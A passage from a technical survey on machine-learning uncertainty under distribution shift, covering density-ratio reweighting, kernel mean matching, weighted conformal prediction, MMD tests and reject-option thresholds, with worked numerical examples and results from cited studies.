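For a numerical target, the entropy and variance splits are again special cases of the same scheme, as Fishkov and colleagues show. They used ensembles whose members each predict a normal distribution, and compared four losses:

- log loss
- squared error of the predicted mean
- the quadratic score, −2p(y) + ∫p(t)² dt
- the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the integrated squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the observed value

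Each loss gives a noise term, averaged over the members, and a disagreement term. For squared error, the noise is the average predicted variance and the disagreement is twice the variance of the predicted means. The factor of 2 appears because the estimate treats each member in turn as the truth and compares all the others with it.

In the OOD test, the networks learned to read the four-digit number formed by four handwritten digits, and the test measured how well the score separated these images from those in other datasets. The other test measured how well the scores identify which predictions to withhold, using a ratio for which lower is better. Both results are averages over several datasets.

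| Loss | OOD AUROC: total | Noise | Disagreement | Withholding: total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.794 | 0.714 | 0.825 | 0.318 | 0.356 | 0.339 |
| Log loss | 0.802 | 0.713 | 0.827 | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.397 |
| Squared error | 0.792 | 0.714 | 0.820 | 0.320 | 0.357 | 0.325 |
| Quadratic | 0.800 | 0.713 | 0.816 | 0.319 | 0.356 | 0.514 |

Disagreement was the best OOD signal and the total was best for withholding predictions, whichever loss defined them. This fits the two tasks, since a noisy target makes a prediction unreliable without making its input unfamiliar. The choice of loss had little effect on OOD detection but a large effect on finding errors from disagreement alone. The noise term's OOD AUROC rose to about 0.78 when it was estimated from the members' pooled distribution. That distribution is wider where the members disagree, so the estimate partly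 measures disagreement.

Log loss can work against OOD detection, because an ensemble that responds to an OOD input by predicting more noise may show less epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two ensemble members predict means of 0 and 2. The divergence between them is 2 nats if both predict a standard deviation of 1, but 0.5 nats if both predict a standard deviation of 2. Fishkov and colleagues saw the same effect in a controlled test, where raising all the predicted variances lowered most of the disagreement measures and left those based on squared error unchanged.

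Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, base all their uncertainty measures on kernel scores, which also cover targets with several components, such as spatial fields and curves. They prove that the kernel's properties determine how the measures respond to extreme values and OOD inputs. In their experiments on OOD detection and active learning, which uses uncertainty to choose the next examples to label, different kernels had different strengths.

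The table below shows how much the choice of kernel can affect the variance term. Suppose an ensemble has ten members, and each predicts a single number with no spread. The table gives the variance term when the members split evenly between two values and when one member differs from the other nine.

| Kernel k(y, y′) | Five against five, 1 apart | Five against five, 3 apart | Five against five, 10 apart | One against nine, 10 apart |
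|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| −½ × distance (CRPS) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Product y × y′ (squared error) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 25 | 9 |

The Gaussian kernel levels off once predictions are a few bandwidths apart. It hardly distinguishes a gap of 3 from a gap of 10, so it cannot rank strange inputs by how strange they are, but a single stray member has little influence. The product kernel's score, by contrast, keeps growing with the gap, and one stray member scores four times as high as an even split 3 apart. It also measures only differences between means. If two members predict the same mean with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their variance term is 0 with the product kernel and 0.08 with the Gaussian.

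No kernel or loss is best for every purpose. For selective prediction, *Uncertainty Quantification With Proper Scoring Rules* recommends a score that matches the task. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) argues that splitting expected loss works badly, whatever the score, for tasks that call for the single most probable value. It instead measures uncertainty from the regions where the predicted density is highest.

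## Using unlabelled deployment inputs

The data-side scores described so far compare an input with the training data alone. A deployed model also receives new inputs, usually without labels, and a sample of them allows a second comparison: whether x is more typical of deployment than of training. The *density ratio* measures this:

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x).

Suppose the inputs are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is 0 in training and 1 in deployment. Dividing the deployment density by the training density gives w(x) = exp(x − 0.5). The inputs 3 and −3 have the same training density, 0.0044, so a score based on that density is the same for both. But w(3) is about 12, which means inputs near 3 are about twelve times as common in deployment as in training, and errors on them now add more to the average error. Inputs near −3 have almost disappeared,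 since w(−3) is about 0.03.

The ratio also lets labelled training data stand in for unlabelled deployment data. If p(y|x) has not changed, then for any loss

average loss in deployment = average of w(x) × loss in training.

Every reweighting method below relies on this identity, and so on the assumption of covariate shift.

### Estimating the density ratio

The most direct approach fits one kernel density estimate to each sample and divides the deployment density by the training density. Both estimates become less accurate as the number of input dimensions grows, and the division magnifies errors where the training density is small. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 inputs per sample, about 60 deployment inputs lie within 0.5 of x = 3, but only about 6 training inputs do. One fewer training input there would raise a simple count-based estimate of the ratio by 20%. A wider bandwidth makes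 the training density estimate less variable but pulls the ratio at x = 3 towards 1. Even with unlimited data, a bandwidth of 0.5 for both densities gives a ratio of 7.4 there instead of the true 12.2, and a bandwidth of 1 gives 3.5.

A classifier can estimate the ratio without estimating either density. Label every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, train a classifier to tell them apart, and write c(x) for its estimated probability that x came from deployment. Bayes' rule then gives

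w(x) = (n_train / n_deploy) × c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With equal sample sizes, the correct c(3) in the example is 0.92. Logistic regression suits this case because log w(x) is exactly linear in x.

The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, though, because small errors near 1 cause large errors in the weights. If the correct probability is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.9999, the error is less than 0.01, but the weight rises from 99 to 9,999. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) proves a general version of this problem. A flexible classifier that separates the two samples perfectly is even worse, because it gives training points weights near zero whether or not the distributions overlap.

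*Kernel mean matching* (KMM) skips the densities and chooses weights for the training points directly, so that the weighted training sample has nearly the same kernel mean embedding as the deployment sample. With training inputs x₁, …, x_n, deployment inputs z₁, …, z_m and φ(x) for the function k(x, ·), it solves

minimise over w: ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B and |(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ − 1| ≤ ε.

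Expanding the square leaves only kernel values between pairs of points:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σₗ wᵢ wₗ k(xᵢ, xₗ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + constant.

The first term penalises putting large weights on training points that resemble one another, and the second increases the weight of training points close to many deployment inputs. The problem is quadratic and convex, so standard software can solve it. The cap B prevents any single point from dominating.

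KMM still depends on the kernel. A linear kernel, k(x, x') = x·x', matches only the means, so it would leave the weights equal if deployment inputs had the same mean as training inputs but twice the spread. KMM also returns weights only for the training points, so it is useful for correcting an average or a threshold but doesn't give w(x) for a new input.

### How much data is left after reweighting

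Unequal weights waste data. The *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

is the number of equally weighted points that would give an average of about the same precision. It generalises the effective number of neighbours in NUQ, where the weights added up to 1. If training inputs follow N(0,1) and deployment inputs follow N(δ,1), the average of w over the training distribution is 1 and the average of w² is exp(δ²), so the ESS is about n × exp(−δ²).

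| Shift δ, in standard deviations | Share of the sample left | Out of 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1 |

δ² is the sum of the squared shifts across independent dimensions. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 64 features gives δ² = 16 and leaves about one ten-millionth of the sample, although no feature has moved far.

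The ESS computed from a sample can also be much too high. For a shift of 2, the average of w² depends mostly on inputs around 4, but only 3 training inputs in 100,000 lie above 4. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of them, so the sum leaves out the largest weights.

One remedy for very large weights is to cap them. In *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, Hou and Xia (2026) simulated training and deployment inputs from normal distributions centred at −1 and 1 that barely overlap. A few training points received enormous weights and made the fitted regression erratic, and capping the weights stabilised it. Capping also introduces bias. In the N(0,1) to N(1,1) example, a cap of 5 raises the ESS from 37% to 48% but removes about 5% of the total weight, all of it from inputs above 2.1, where deployment differs most from training.

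Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first compare deployment with a mixture of both distributions. The *relative density ratio* is

r(x) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α),

where α is the deployment share of the mixture. It never exceeds 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate with a kernel method, and unlike ordinary KMM their estimator gives a value for any input. They then cap r and convert it back to w. The cap is necessary because the conversion is delicate near the limit. With α = ½, r = 1.978 corresponds to w = 90, and r = 1.990 to w = 199. Their guarantees require r to be smooth enough for the kernel's function space and w to have a finite moment of order above 2 under the training distribution.

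No estimator or cap helps where training data are missing, because reweighting only changes the importance of points that exist. Suppose training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and deployment inputs are uniform on [0, 2]. Every training point has w = ½, so the ESS is 100%, yet half the deployment inputs lie where there are no training data. The warning sign is that the average weight is ½ instead of 1. KMM's constraint on the average removes this sign by forcing the weights back up to an average of about 1.

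### Adjusting confidence with the ratio

*Distributionally robust prediction* puts the ratio inside the classifier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, divide each class's logit z_y(x) by w(x) before converting the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) ∝ exp(z_y(x) / w(x)).

If the logits of two classes differ by 3, the confidence is normally 95%. It falls to 56% at w = 12 and rises to 99.8% at w = ½. The formula solves a game in which the predictor minimises the log loss on deployment inputs while an adversary chooses the label probabilities that maximise it. The adversary must reproduce certain feature averages of the labelled training data. This constrains it tightly where training data are common but hardly at all where they are rare, so the safest prediction in those rare regions is close to uniform.

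Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. They grouped the photographs by the share of human annotators who had matched them to their class. In the hardest group, where at most 20% had done so, the calibration error was 0.269 for the ordinary network, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.013 with the robust method. On other datasets, the robust method tended to be underconfident. Its density-ratio estimator is trained partly on the classification loss, so they warn that its estimates may not match the true ratio.

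An input can have a small w(x) and still be unlike the training data. Suppose the Gaussian example had a second feature that follows N(0,1) in both training and deployment. The input (0.5, 10) would then have w = 1, so the formula would not change its confidence, even though its second feature is ten standard deviations from the mean in both distributions. The ratio therefore complements a density score but cannot replace it.

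*Importance-weighted calibration* keeps the prediction formula but changes how the temperature is fitted. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) choose the temperature that minimises a weighted error on labelled validation data from the training distribution, with weights from a classifier. To keep the weights small, another version first learns *aligned features*, which make training and deployment inputs hard to tell apart. The table gives calibration error in percent on the deployment data. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and the last row uses two sets of pictures of office objects.

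| Training → deployment | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4 | 36.9 | 7.7 | 10.6 |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 10.9 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 33.9 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 8.6 |
| DSLR camera → Amazon | 35.1 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 21.3 |

Weights alone helped greatly in one case and hurt in two. For MNIST to SVHN, most handwritten digits look nothing like house numbers and get weights near zero, so the temperature depends on a handful of examples. Repeating the procedure on the same data changed those weights considerably, and the calibration error had a standard deviation of 9 points. Aligned features were more dependable, but aligning the two samples does not ensure that the same feature vector implies the same label in both, so the alignment can itself create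 a difference in p(y|features) between them.

The theory shows the same fragility. Park and colleagues assume that w never exceeds some number U, and their bound on the calibration error multiplies the classifier's squared estimation error by (1 + U)⁴. At U = 12 that factor is 28,561, so a squared estimation error of 0.001 adds about 29 to the bound, although the calibration error itself cannot exceed 2.

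### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty as a set of labels. At 90% coverage, these sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every kind of input. The usual version scores each example in a labelled calibration set that the model hasn't trained on. The score can be, for example, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. The method then finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below that threshold. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, provided the calibration data and the new input come from the same distribution.

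Under covariate shift, Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors restored the guarantee in 2019 by weighting each calibration score by w(xᵢ). They also include the new input, with weight w(x) and a score of infinity because its true score is unknown. If 99 calibration points have weights that add up to 99, a new input with w(x) = 12.2 has 12.2/111.2, or 11%, of the total weight. No finite threshold can cover 90% of the total weight, so the prediction set has to contain every label. At w(x) = 0.6, the new input has 0.6% of the weight and barely affects the threshold. The size of the set can therefore serve as a warning about an individual prediction.

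The guarantee is exact only if w is known. *KMM-CP* estimates the weights with kernel mean matching and applies one threshold to the whole batch, leaving out the new input's own weight. Laghuvarapu and colleagues bound the resulting gap between actual and stated coverage by

B_H × MMD + 2a + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √ESS,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels. MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy left after weighting. The constants B_H and a describe how well functions in the kernel's space can approximate the way the scores depend on x. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, since stronger weights reduce the first term and increase the last. As a guarantee it is weak for small datasets. With 305 calibration molecules, the smallest number in the experiments, and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.36 even if all weights are equal.

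KMM-CP also has a selective step for deployment inputs without nearby calibration data. It gives each deployment input a selection weight between 0 and 1, optimises these weights together with the calibration weights, and requires the selection weights to average at least one half. It then drops inputs with a selection weight below 0.2, makes no prediction for them, and repeats ordinary KMM on the rest.

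Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested this on five datasets of molecules, each with a yes-or-no property to predict. The test molecules were the 15% furthest from the centre of each dataset by chemical structure. The table gives the actual coverage, in percent, when the stated coverage was 90%, averaged over five runs. The kernel density estimates used 8 features, and the other weighting methods used 64.

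| Property | No weights | Density estimates | Classifier | KMM | Selective KMM | Molecules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity (AMES) | 69.8 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 71% |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 58.6 | 84.6 | 93.1 | 84.7 | 89.2 | 58% |
| Entry into the brain (BBB) | 43.9 | 62.9 | 46.7 | 71.9 | 68.5 | 60% |
| Cardiac toxicity (hERG) | 91.2 | 90.7 | 91.0 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 77% |
| Activity against HIV | 68.4 | 72.7 | 99.7 | 78.7 | 88.0 | 62% |

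Unweighted prediction sets were badly overconfident on four of the five collections. With selective KMM, coverage was within two percentage points of 90% on every collection except BBB, where about a third of the sets missed the true label. With the classifier's weights, the sets for HIV contained the true label 99.7% of the time at every stated level, even 50%. This would happen if a few calibration molecules held nearly all the weight, so that the threshold was the same score at every level.

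In its main result, KMM-CP reduces the average gap between stated and actual coverage by 55% compared with the 8-feature density estimates, but most of that reduction comes from the selective step. Averaged over the five collections and all stated levels, the gap was 0.140 for the density estimates, 0.113 for ordinary KMM (a 19% reduction) and 0.063 for selective KMM. Selective KMM also had an easier test, because its coverage counts only the molecules it kept. Scoring the other methods on those same molecules would have been a fairer comparison.

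The paper describes the method as more efficient, which for conformal prediction normally means smaller sets, but it reports no set sizes. This is a serious gap for two-class problems, because a set containing both labels always includes the correct one but gives no information about which it is. Readers can't tell from the coverage figures alone whether the threshold is well placed or often lets both labels into the set.

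### Testing a batch with maximum mean discrepancy

The same distance that KMM minimises can test whether a batch of deployment inputs differs from the training inputs. The squared MMD is

average k(x, x') + average k(z, z') − 2 × average k(x, z),

where x and x' are training inputs, and z and z' deployment inputs. If the samples come from one distribution, pairs across samples are as similar as pairs within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge what counts as close, a *permutation test* pools the two samples, splits them at random many times and recomputes the MMD for each split. The observed value is significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 5% of the random splits give one as large.

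With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the true MMD between N(0,1) and N(1,1) is 0.42, and between N(0,1) and N(2,1) it is 0.75. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test detects any shift in the inputs, even a harmless one.

To get from a distance to a statement about error, Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, consider every distribution close enough to the training distribution. Such a set of candidate distributions is called a *credal set*. Theirs contains each joint distribution Q that meets two conditions:

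- the MMD between its inputs and the training inputs is at most ε
- its label probabilities differ from the training ones by at most η, in total variation averaged over Q's inputs

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss under any Q in the set then satisfies

|loss under Q − loss in training| ≤ Bε + 2a + η.

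The bound follows from splitting the model's expected loss at x into a function in the kernel's space, with norm at most B, and a remainder of at most a. Changing the input distribution changes the average of the first part by at most Bε, by the definition of the MMD. The remainder contributes at most a under each of the two distributions, and the change in labels adds at most η.

B and a have to hold for the true expected loss across the whole population, which a good fit on a sample does not establish. Unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in labels, so η has to come from an assumption or from new labels. Only ε can be estimated from inputs, and it needs a safety margin. With a Gaussian kernel and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.07 for samples of 10,000 and 0.74 for samples of 100. The larger margin is about as large as the true MMD for a shift of two standard deviations.

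The bound can be very loose even with good estimates. With B = 1, a = 0 and η = 0, it allows the error rate to rise by 42 percentage points for a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), because the credal set also contains shifts of that size in the most harmful direction. Ariq and colleagues therefore add a version that uses the direction of the observed shift. They want to decide whether an updated model can safely replace an existing one. In a simulation, the update's error rate was 0.576 higher than the old model's on the training distribution and 0.576 lower in deployment. The update was accepted in all 1,000 repetitions with the directional bound and in none with the bound based on distance alone.

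On real forest-cover data, the method rejected every update. This avoided some updates that would have raised the error rate by up to 2.75 percentage points in the planned tests, but it also missed small gains detectable with 10,000 new labels. The image tests violated the method's assumptions, and one term of the bound alone came to 46 percentage points. The credal set is thus a precise way to state what must be true for a model to be safe, but it isn't yet a practical guarantee for neural networks.

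### A prior that depends on the new input

In an ordinary Bayesian model, an unlabelled input does not change the range of plausible parameters. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) argue in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that it should. Their example is a logistic regression with two features, one of which hardly varies in training. The training data can't separate that feature's coefficient from the intercept, which is harmless until an input has a new value of the feature. The prediction then depends on a coefficient that the training data didn't determine, and we can tell this from the input without a label.

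Their method, VIDS, makes the prior depend on the new input x*. For a classifier with parameters θ, the prior is

p(θ | x₁, …, x_N, x*) ∝ product of p(y|x, θ) over all labels y and all inputs x, including x*.

With two labels, each unlabelled input contributes a factor q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of label 1. The factor is largest at q = ½. A parameter setting that predicts 0.99 at x* gets a factor about 25 times smaller than one that predicts 0.5, so adding x* favours settings that predict close to ½ there. If x* lies among many training points with consistent labels, those settings fit the labels badly, and one extra factor makes little difference. If x* is far from the training data, a prediction near ½ doesn't conflict with any training labels, so the extra factor can pull the prediction towards ½.

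Slavutsky and Blei object to plain distance scores because shifts of the same size can harm predictions by very different amounts. Training data concentrated near a class boundary can support good predictions across the whole range, but data from only the two extremes leave the boundary's position unknown. In a simulation of the second case, VIDS correctly assigned higher uncertainty to the unseen middle. Its calibration error was 0.011, compared with 0.034 for DUE and 0.099 for SNGP.

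VIDS doesn't need a deployment sample for training. It trains a network to produce a distribution over the last layer's weights for any x*, using many small random subsamples of the training data as artificial deployment sets. Some subsamples will differ from the full dataset by chance and so imitate a shift. The paper proves that, with enough subsamples, at least one will probably resemble the real deployment distribution, provided that the training data cover the same regions. For inputs sorted into 10 bins and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof requires more than 10²² subsamples, but the experiments used 10 or 30.

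On real image and tabular data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six classification tests and the lowest or a comparable error in three regression tests. But the paper measures calibration only on simulated data, so the real-data results are evidence that VIDS predicts better under shift, not that it estimates uncertainty better. The shifts were also partial, since a tenth of each training set came from the group that dominated the test set.

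### Flags on batches and flags on single predictions

Checking a batch of inputs together can detect shifts that no single input reveals. If the mean of N(0,1) inputs moves by 0.2, w(x) stays between 0.66 and 1.46 for every input within two standard deviations of the old mean, so none of these inputs looks unusual. But the average of 1,000 inputs is more than six standard errors from its old value. The natural response is to correct the whole batch, as the London mammography study did with a new threshold, because withholding individual predictions would mean choosing inputs almost at random.

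A batch statistic can also miss a few abnormal inputs. If 10 out of 10,000 deployment inputs come from a broken sensor and the rest are normal, the broken ones contribute at most 0.0014 to the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, far below the margin of 0.07 at that sample size. A density or nearest-neighbour score can catch each of the ten as it arrives. MMD, effective sample size and the credal bound describe a batch, while the density ratio at x, the weighted conformal set with the input's own weight, and the VIDS prediction concern one input.

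The selective step of KMM-CP falls between the two, since it decides on each molecule separately but only in relation to the batch. Shrinking all its weights by the same factor also shrinks the mismatch it minimises, so the solution tends to keep no more than the required average of one half, even if the shift is mild. The same molecule can therefore pass in one batch and fail in another, depending on which others arrive with it.

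## From an uncertainty score to a flag

An uncertainty score affects decisions only once someone sets a threshold for it. Below the threshold, the system uses the model's prediction. Above it, the system can withhold the prediction (*abstain*), send the case to a person (*defer*), or gather more information first. The best threshold depends on the drawbacks of each of these options.

### Chow's rule

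As in NUQ's abstention rule, let a wrong prediction cost 1 and abstaining cost c. If the prediction at x is wrong with probability r(x), predicting costs r(x) on average, while abstaining always costs c. The cheaper choice is to

predict if r(x) ≤ c, and abstain if r(x) > c.

Choosing the option with the lower expected loss at every input also gives the lowest average loss of any rule. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. It works for any loss function if r(x) stands for the expected loss of predicting.

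With two classes and c = 0.2, the rule predicts only when one class has a probability of at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Applying the rule therefore requires only knowing which side of the threshold an input falls on.

Deferring to a person introduces that person's own errors. If an error counts as a loss of 1, a review adds a loss of c, and the reviewer errs with probability m(x), then deferring is better only if the model's error probability r(x) > c + m(x). Suppose a review adds a loss of 0.05 and the model has a 30% chance of error on an ambiguous scan. If a doctor who sees only the same scan errs 28% of the time, deferring has an expected loss of 0.33, so it is better to keep the model's prediction, which has an expected loss of 0.30.

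### The risk-coverage curve

The cost c can be hard to set, for example when missed cancers must be weighed against radiologists' hours. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares Chow's formulation with two that don't need c. One accepts as many predictions as possible while keeping their error rate below a limit. The other minimises that error rate while accepting at least a given share. All three lead to a threshold on r(x), because if a rule rejects some inputs and accepts equally common ones with a higher r(x), swapping them lowers the error rate without changing the share accepted.

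*Coverage* here means the share of predictions accepted, not the coverage of a conformal set or of the training data. *Selective risk* is the average loss on accepted predictions, and a *risk-coverage curve* plots it against coverage for every possible threshold. For a model that is right 80% of the time, a perfect ordering would accept all the correct predictions before any wrong ones, so the error rate would be zero up to 80% coverage, 11% at 90% coverage and 20% at full coverage. A random ordering would give an error rate of 20% throughout.

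*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measured the gap between real curves and the perfect one. Rescaling a score with an increasing function cannot narrow this gap, because it leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. Temperature scaling can reorder inputs slightly when there are more than two classes, but on CIFAR-100 it improved calibration and barely narrowed the gap. Ensembles narrowed the gap most.

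The gap widened as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and also when a cancer detector moved to a different hospital. Part of the increase follows from lower accuracy, which leaves more room between a random and a perfect ordering. At 80% coverage, a random ordering falls 5 percentage points short of a perfect one for a model with 95% accuracy, and 20 points short for a model with 80% accuracy. A wider gap therefore doesn't prove that the score has become worse at ranking predictions.

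### Setting the threshold

The usual method is to compute the score on held-out data from the training distribution and set the threshold at a quantile of those scores. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of inputs from that distribution, and finding it requires no labels. With only 200 held-out inputs, the fraction flagged among new inputs from the same distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

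A threshold set for a 5% alarm rate in training may give a different rate after a shift. If the training scores follow N(0,1), that threshold is 1.645. Raising every score by 1 in deployment increases the alarm rate to 26%, and lowering every score by 1 reduces it to 0.4%. The model's error rate can change independently of the alarm rate.

In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) trained models on one hospital's intensive care records to predict deaths, then applied them to patients from about 200 other American hospitals. Their acceptance rule amounted to a cut-off on confidence, which was almost the same in both settings.

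| Model | Flagged, same hospital | Flagged, other hospitals | Errors among accepted, same hospital | Errors among accepted, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.6% | 9.4% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 10.9% | 19.6% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

One alarm rate fell by a third and the other nearly doubled, while the error rates barely moved.

With labels, one can choose a threshold that directly limits the error rate. Yu and colleagues tested 26 confidence cut-offs on a calibration sample and chose the lowest one that passed a strict statistical test for keeping errors below a limit. When predicting death, this method certified an error rate of at most 10% while accepting 86 to 97% of predictions. When predicting stays longer than 72 hours, the main model was wrong 22% of the time, and with a limit of 20%, only 15% of predictions were accepted on average. The guarantee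 holds only if calibration and deployment patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so it no longer applies under domain shift.

Another threshold accepts a two-class prediction only if its conformal set contains exactly one label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) warn in *Classification with Reject Option* that the error rate among accepted predictions differs from the one the user specified, because empty sets are always wrong and sets with both labels are always right. If 5% of all sets miss the true label, 1% of all sets are empty and 59% contain one label, the error rate among single-label sets is (5 − 1)/59, or 6.8%. This calculation also requires exchangeability.

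### The same flag at two error rates

Even if a flag's detection rates stay the same after the shift, the chance that a flagged or unflagged prediction is wrong can change. Suppose a flag marks 80% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 predictions, first with 5% wrong and then with 30%.

| | 5% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 500 | 3,000 |
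| Wrong and flagged | 400 | 2,400 |
| Correct but flagged | 950 | 700 |
| Flagged in total | 1,350 | 3,100 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 29.6% | 77.4% |
| Unflagged predictions | 8,650 | 6,900 |
| Share of unflagged predictions that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.7% |

Whatever the prior odds of an error, a flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and no flag multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. The flag therefore looks better after the shift, because three in four flagged predictions are wrong, but the unflagged predictions, which nobody reviews, are wrong seven times as often as before the shift. If the flag also caught only half the errors, 19% of the unflagged predictions would be wrong.

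The alarm rate does not determine the error rate either. An alarm rate of 31% is consistent with the second column, but it could also occur if the error rate stayed at 5% and the flag now marked 28% of correct predictions.

Some methods of choosing a threshold don't account for the base rate of unreliable predictions. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity on internal validation data. The resulting flag detected 84.3% of unreliable segmentations and passed 79.6% of reliable ones. At those rates, 18% of flagged segmentations would be unreliable if 5% of all segmentations were, and 64% would be if 30% were.

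### What to do with a flagged input

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes *novelty rejection*, which corresponds to data-side uncertainty, from *ambiguity rejection*, which corresponds to target-side uncertainty. If the training data cover an input poorly, the remedy is to label similar inputs and retrain, or to switch to a model already trained on such inputs. If the target is ambiguous, the remedy is a better measurement, such as a second scan or a laboratory test, or review by a person who can weigh information the model lacks.

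*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis alarm in two San Diego emergency departments that automatically gathers more information when a patient's risk score is intermediate. Scores above 0.75 trigger an alarm at once. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model first searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. In 754 visits in 2024, 58.2% of the alarms were correct, compared with 25.1% for the risk model alone, and both versions had a sensitivity of 70.8%. The system did not refuse any predictions, so the gain came entirely from the extra information.

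Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues reject a prediction as novel if its conformal set is empty and as ambiguous if the set contains two labels. Whether this interpretation holds depends on the score. If the score is 1 minus the class probability, a set is empty when both class probabilities fall below the cut-off, which happens near 50/50. Empty sets then mark ambiguous inputs, and an unfamiliar input with a confident prediction still gets a single label. A score based on distance to the training data would fit the interpretation better.

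The two sides can also lead to opposite decisions. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives an example in which the input x follows N(0,1), the target is a straight-line function of x plus noise, and the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². The paper's rule abstains when the *regret*, another name for the excess risk, exceeds a limit. With ten typical training points, a flat prior and squared error, the values are approximately as follows.

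| Input | Noise variance | Regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, amid the training data | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| x = −6, far from the training data | 0.3 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

With a limit of 1, the regret rule predicts at 0 and abstains at −6. Chow's rule, with the same limit and full knowledge of the distribution, would abstain at 0 and predict at −6. Abstaining on regret makes sense when an abstention triggers data collection, because more data would hardly improve the prediction at 0, but it would be a poor safeguard for someone who needs accurate predictions.

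### When to add the two sides

The expected loss of a prediction is the noise plus the regret, so their sum is the right score for Chow's rule. But the sum doesn't separate the two, which matters when the next step depends on why the score is high. An input with a noise of 0.30 and a regret of 0.05 has the same total as one with a noise of 0.05 and a regret of 0.30, but the first needs a better measurement and the second needs training data.

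Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, derive the best score for a user who limits both the average loss and the average regret of accepted predictions. Write A for the noise and E for the regret at x, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the prices that the two limits put on loss and regret, neither of them negative. The best rule accepts x if μ₁(A + E) + μ₂E stays below a constant, which is the same as

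μ₁A + (μ₁ + μ₂)E ≤ constant.

Regret therefore always gets at least as much weight as noise. If only the limit on loss matters, μ₂ is 0 and the score is the plain sum of the two. If only the limit on regret matters, μ₁ is 0 and the score does not include noise. The theorem applies to the true A and E, so estimates of them may need different weights.

Combining two imperfect signals can also rank predictions better than either signal alone. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) ranked predictions by entropy and by how far the learned distribution could change before the predicted class did, then took a weighted average of the ranks. The combined ranking beat both single rankings on 8 of 14 datasets, by at most 1.4 percentage points of average accuracy. A system can use a combined score to decide which inputs to flag and still report data-side and target-side uncertainty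 separately.

### From the laboratory to the race track

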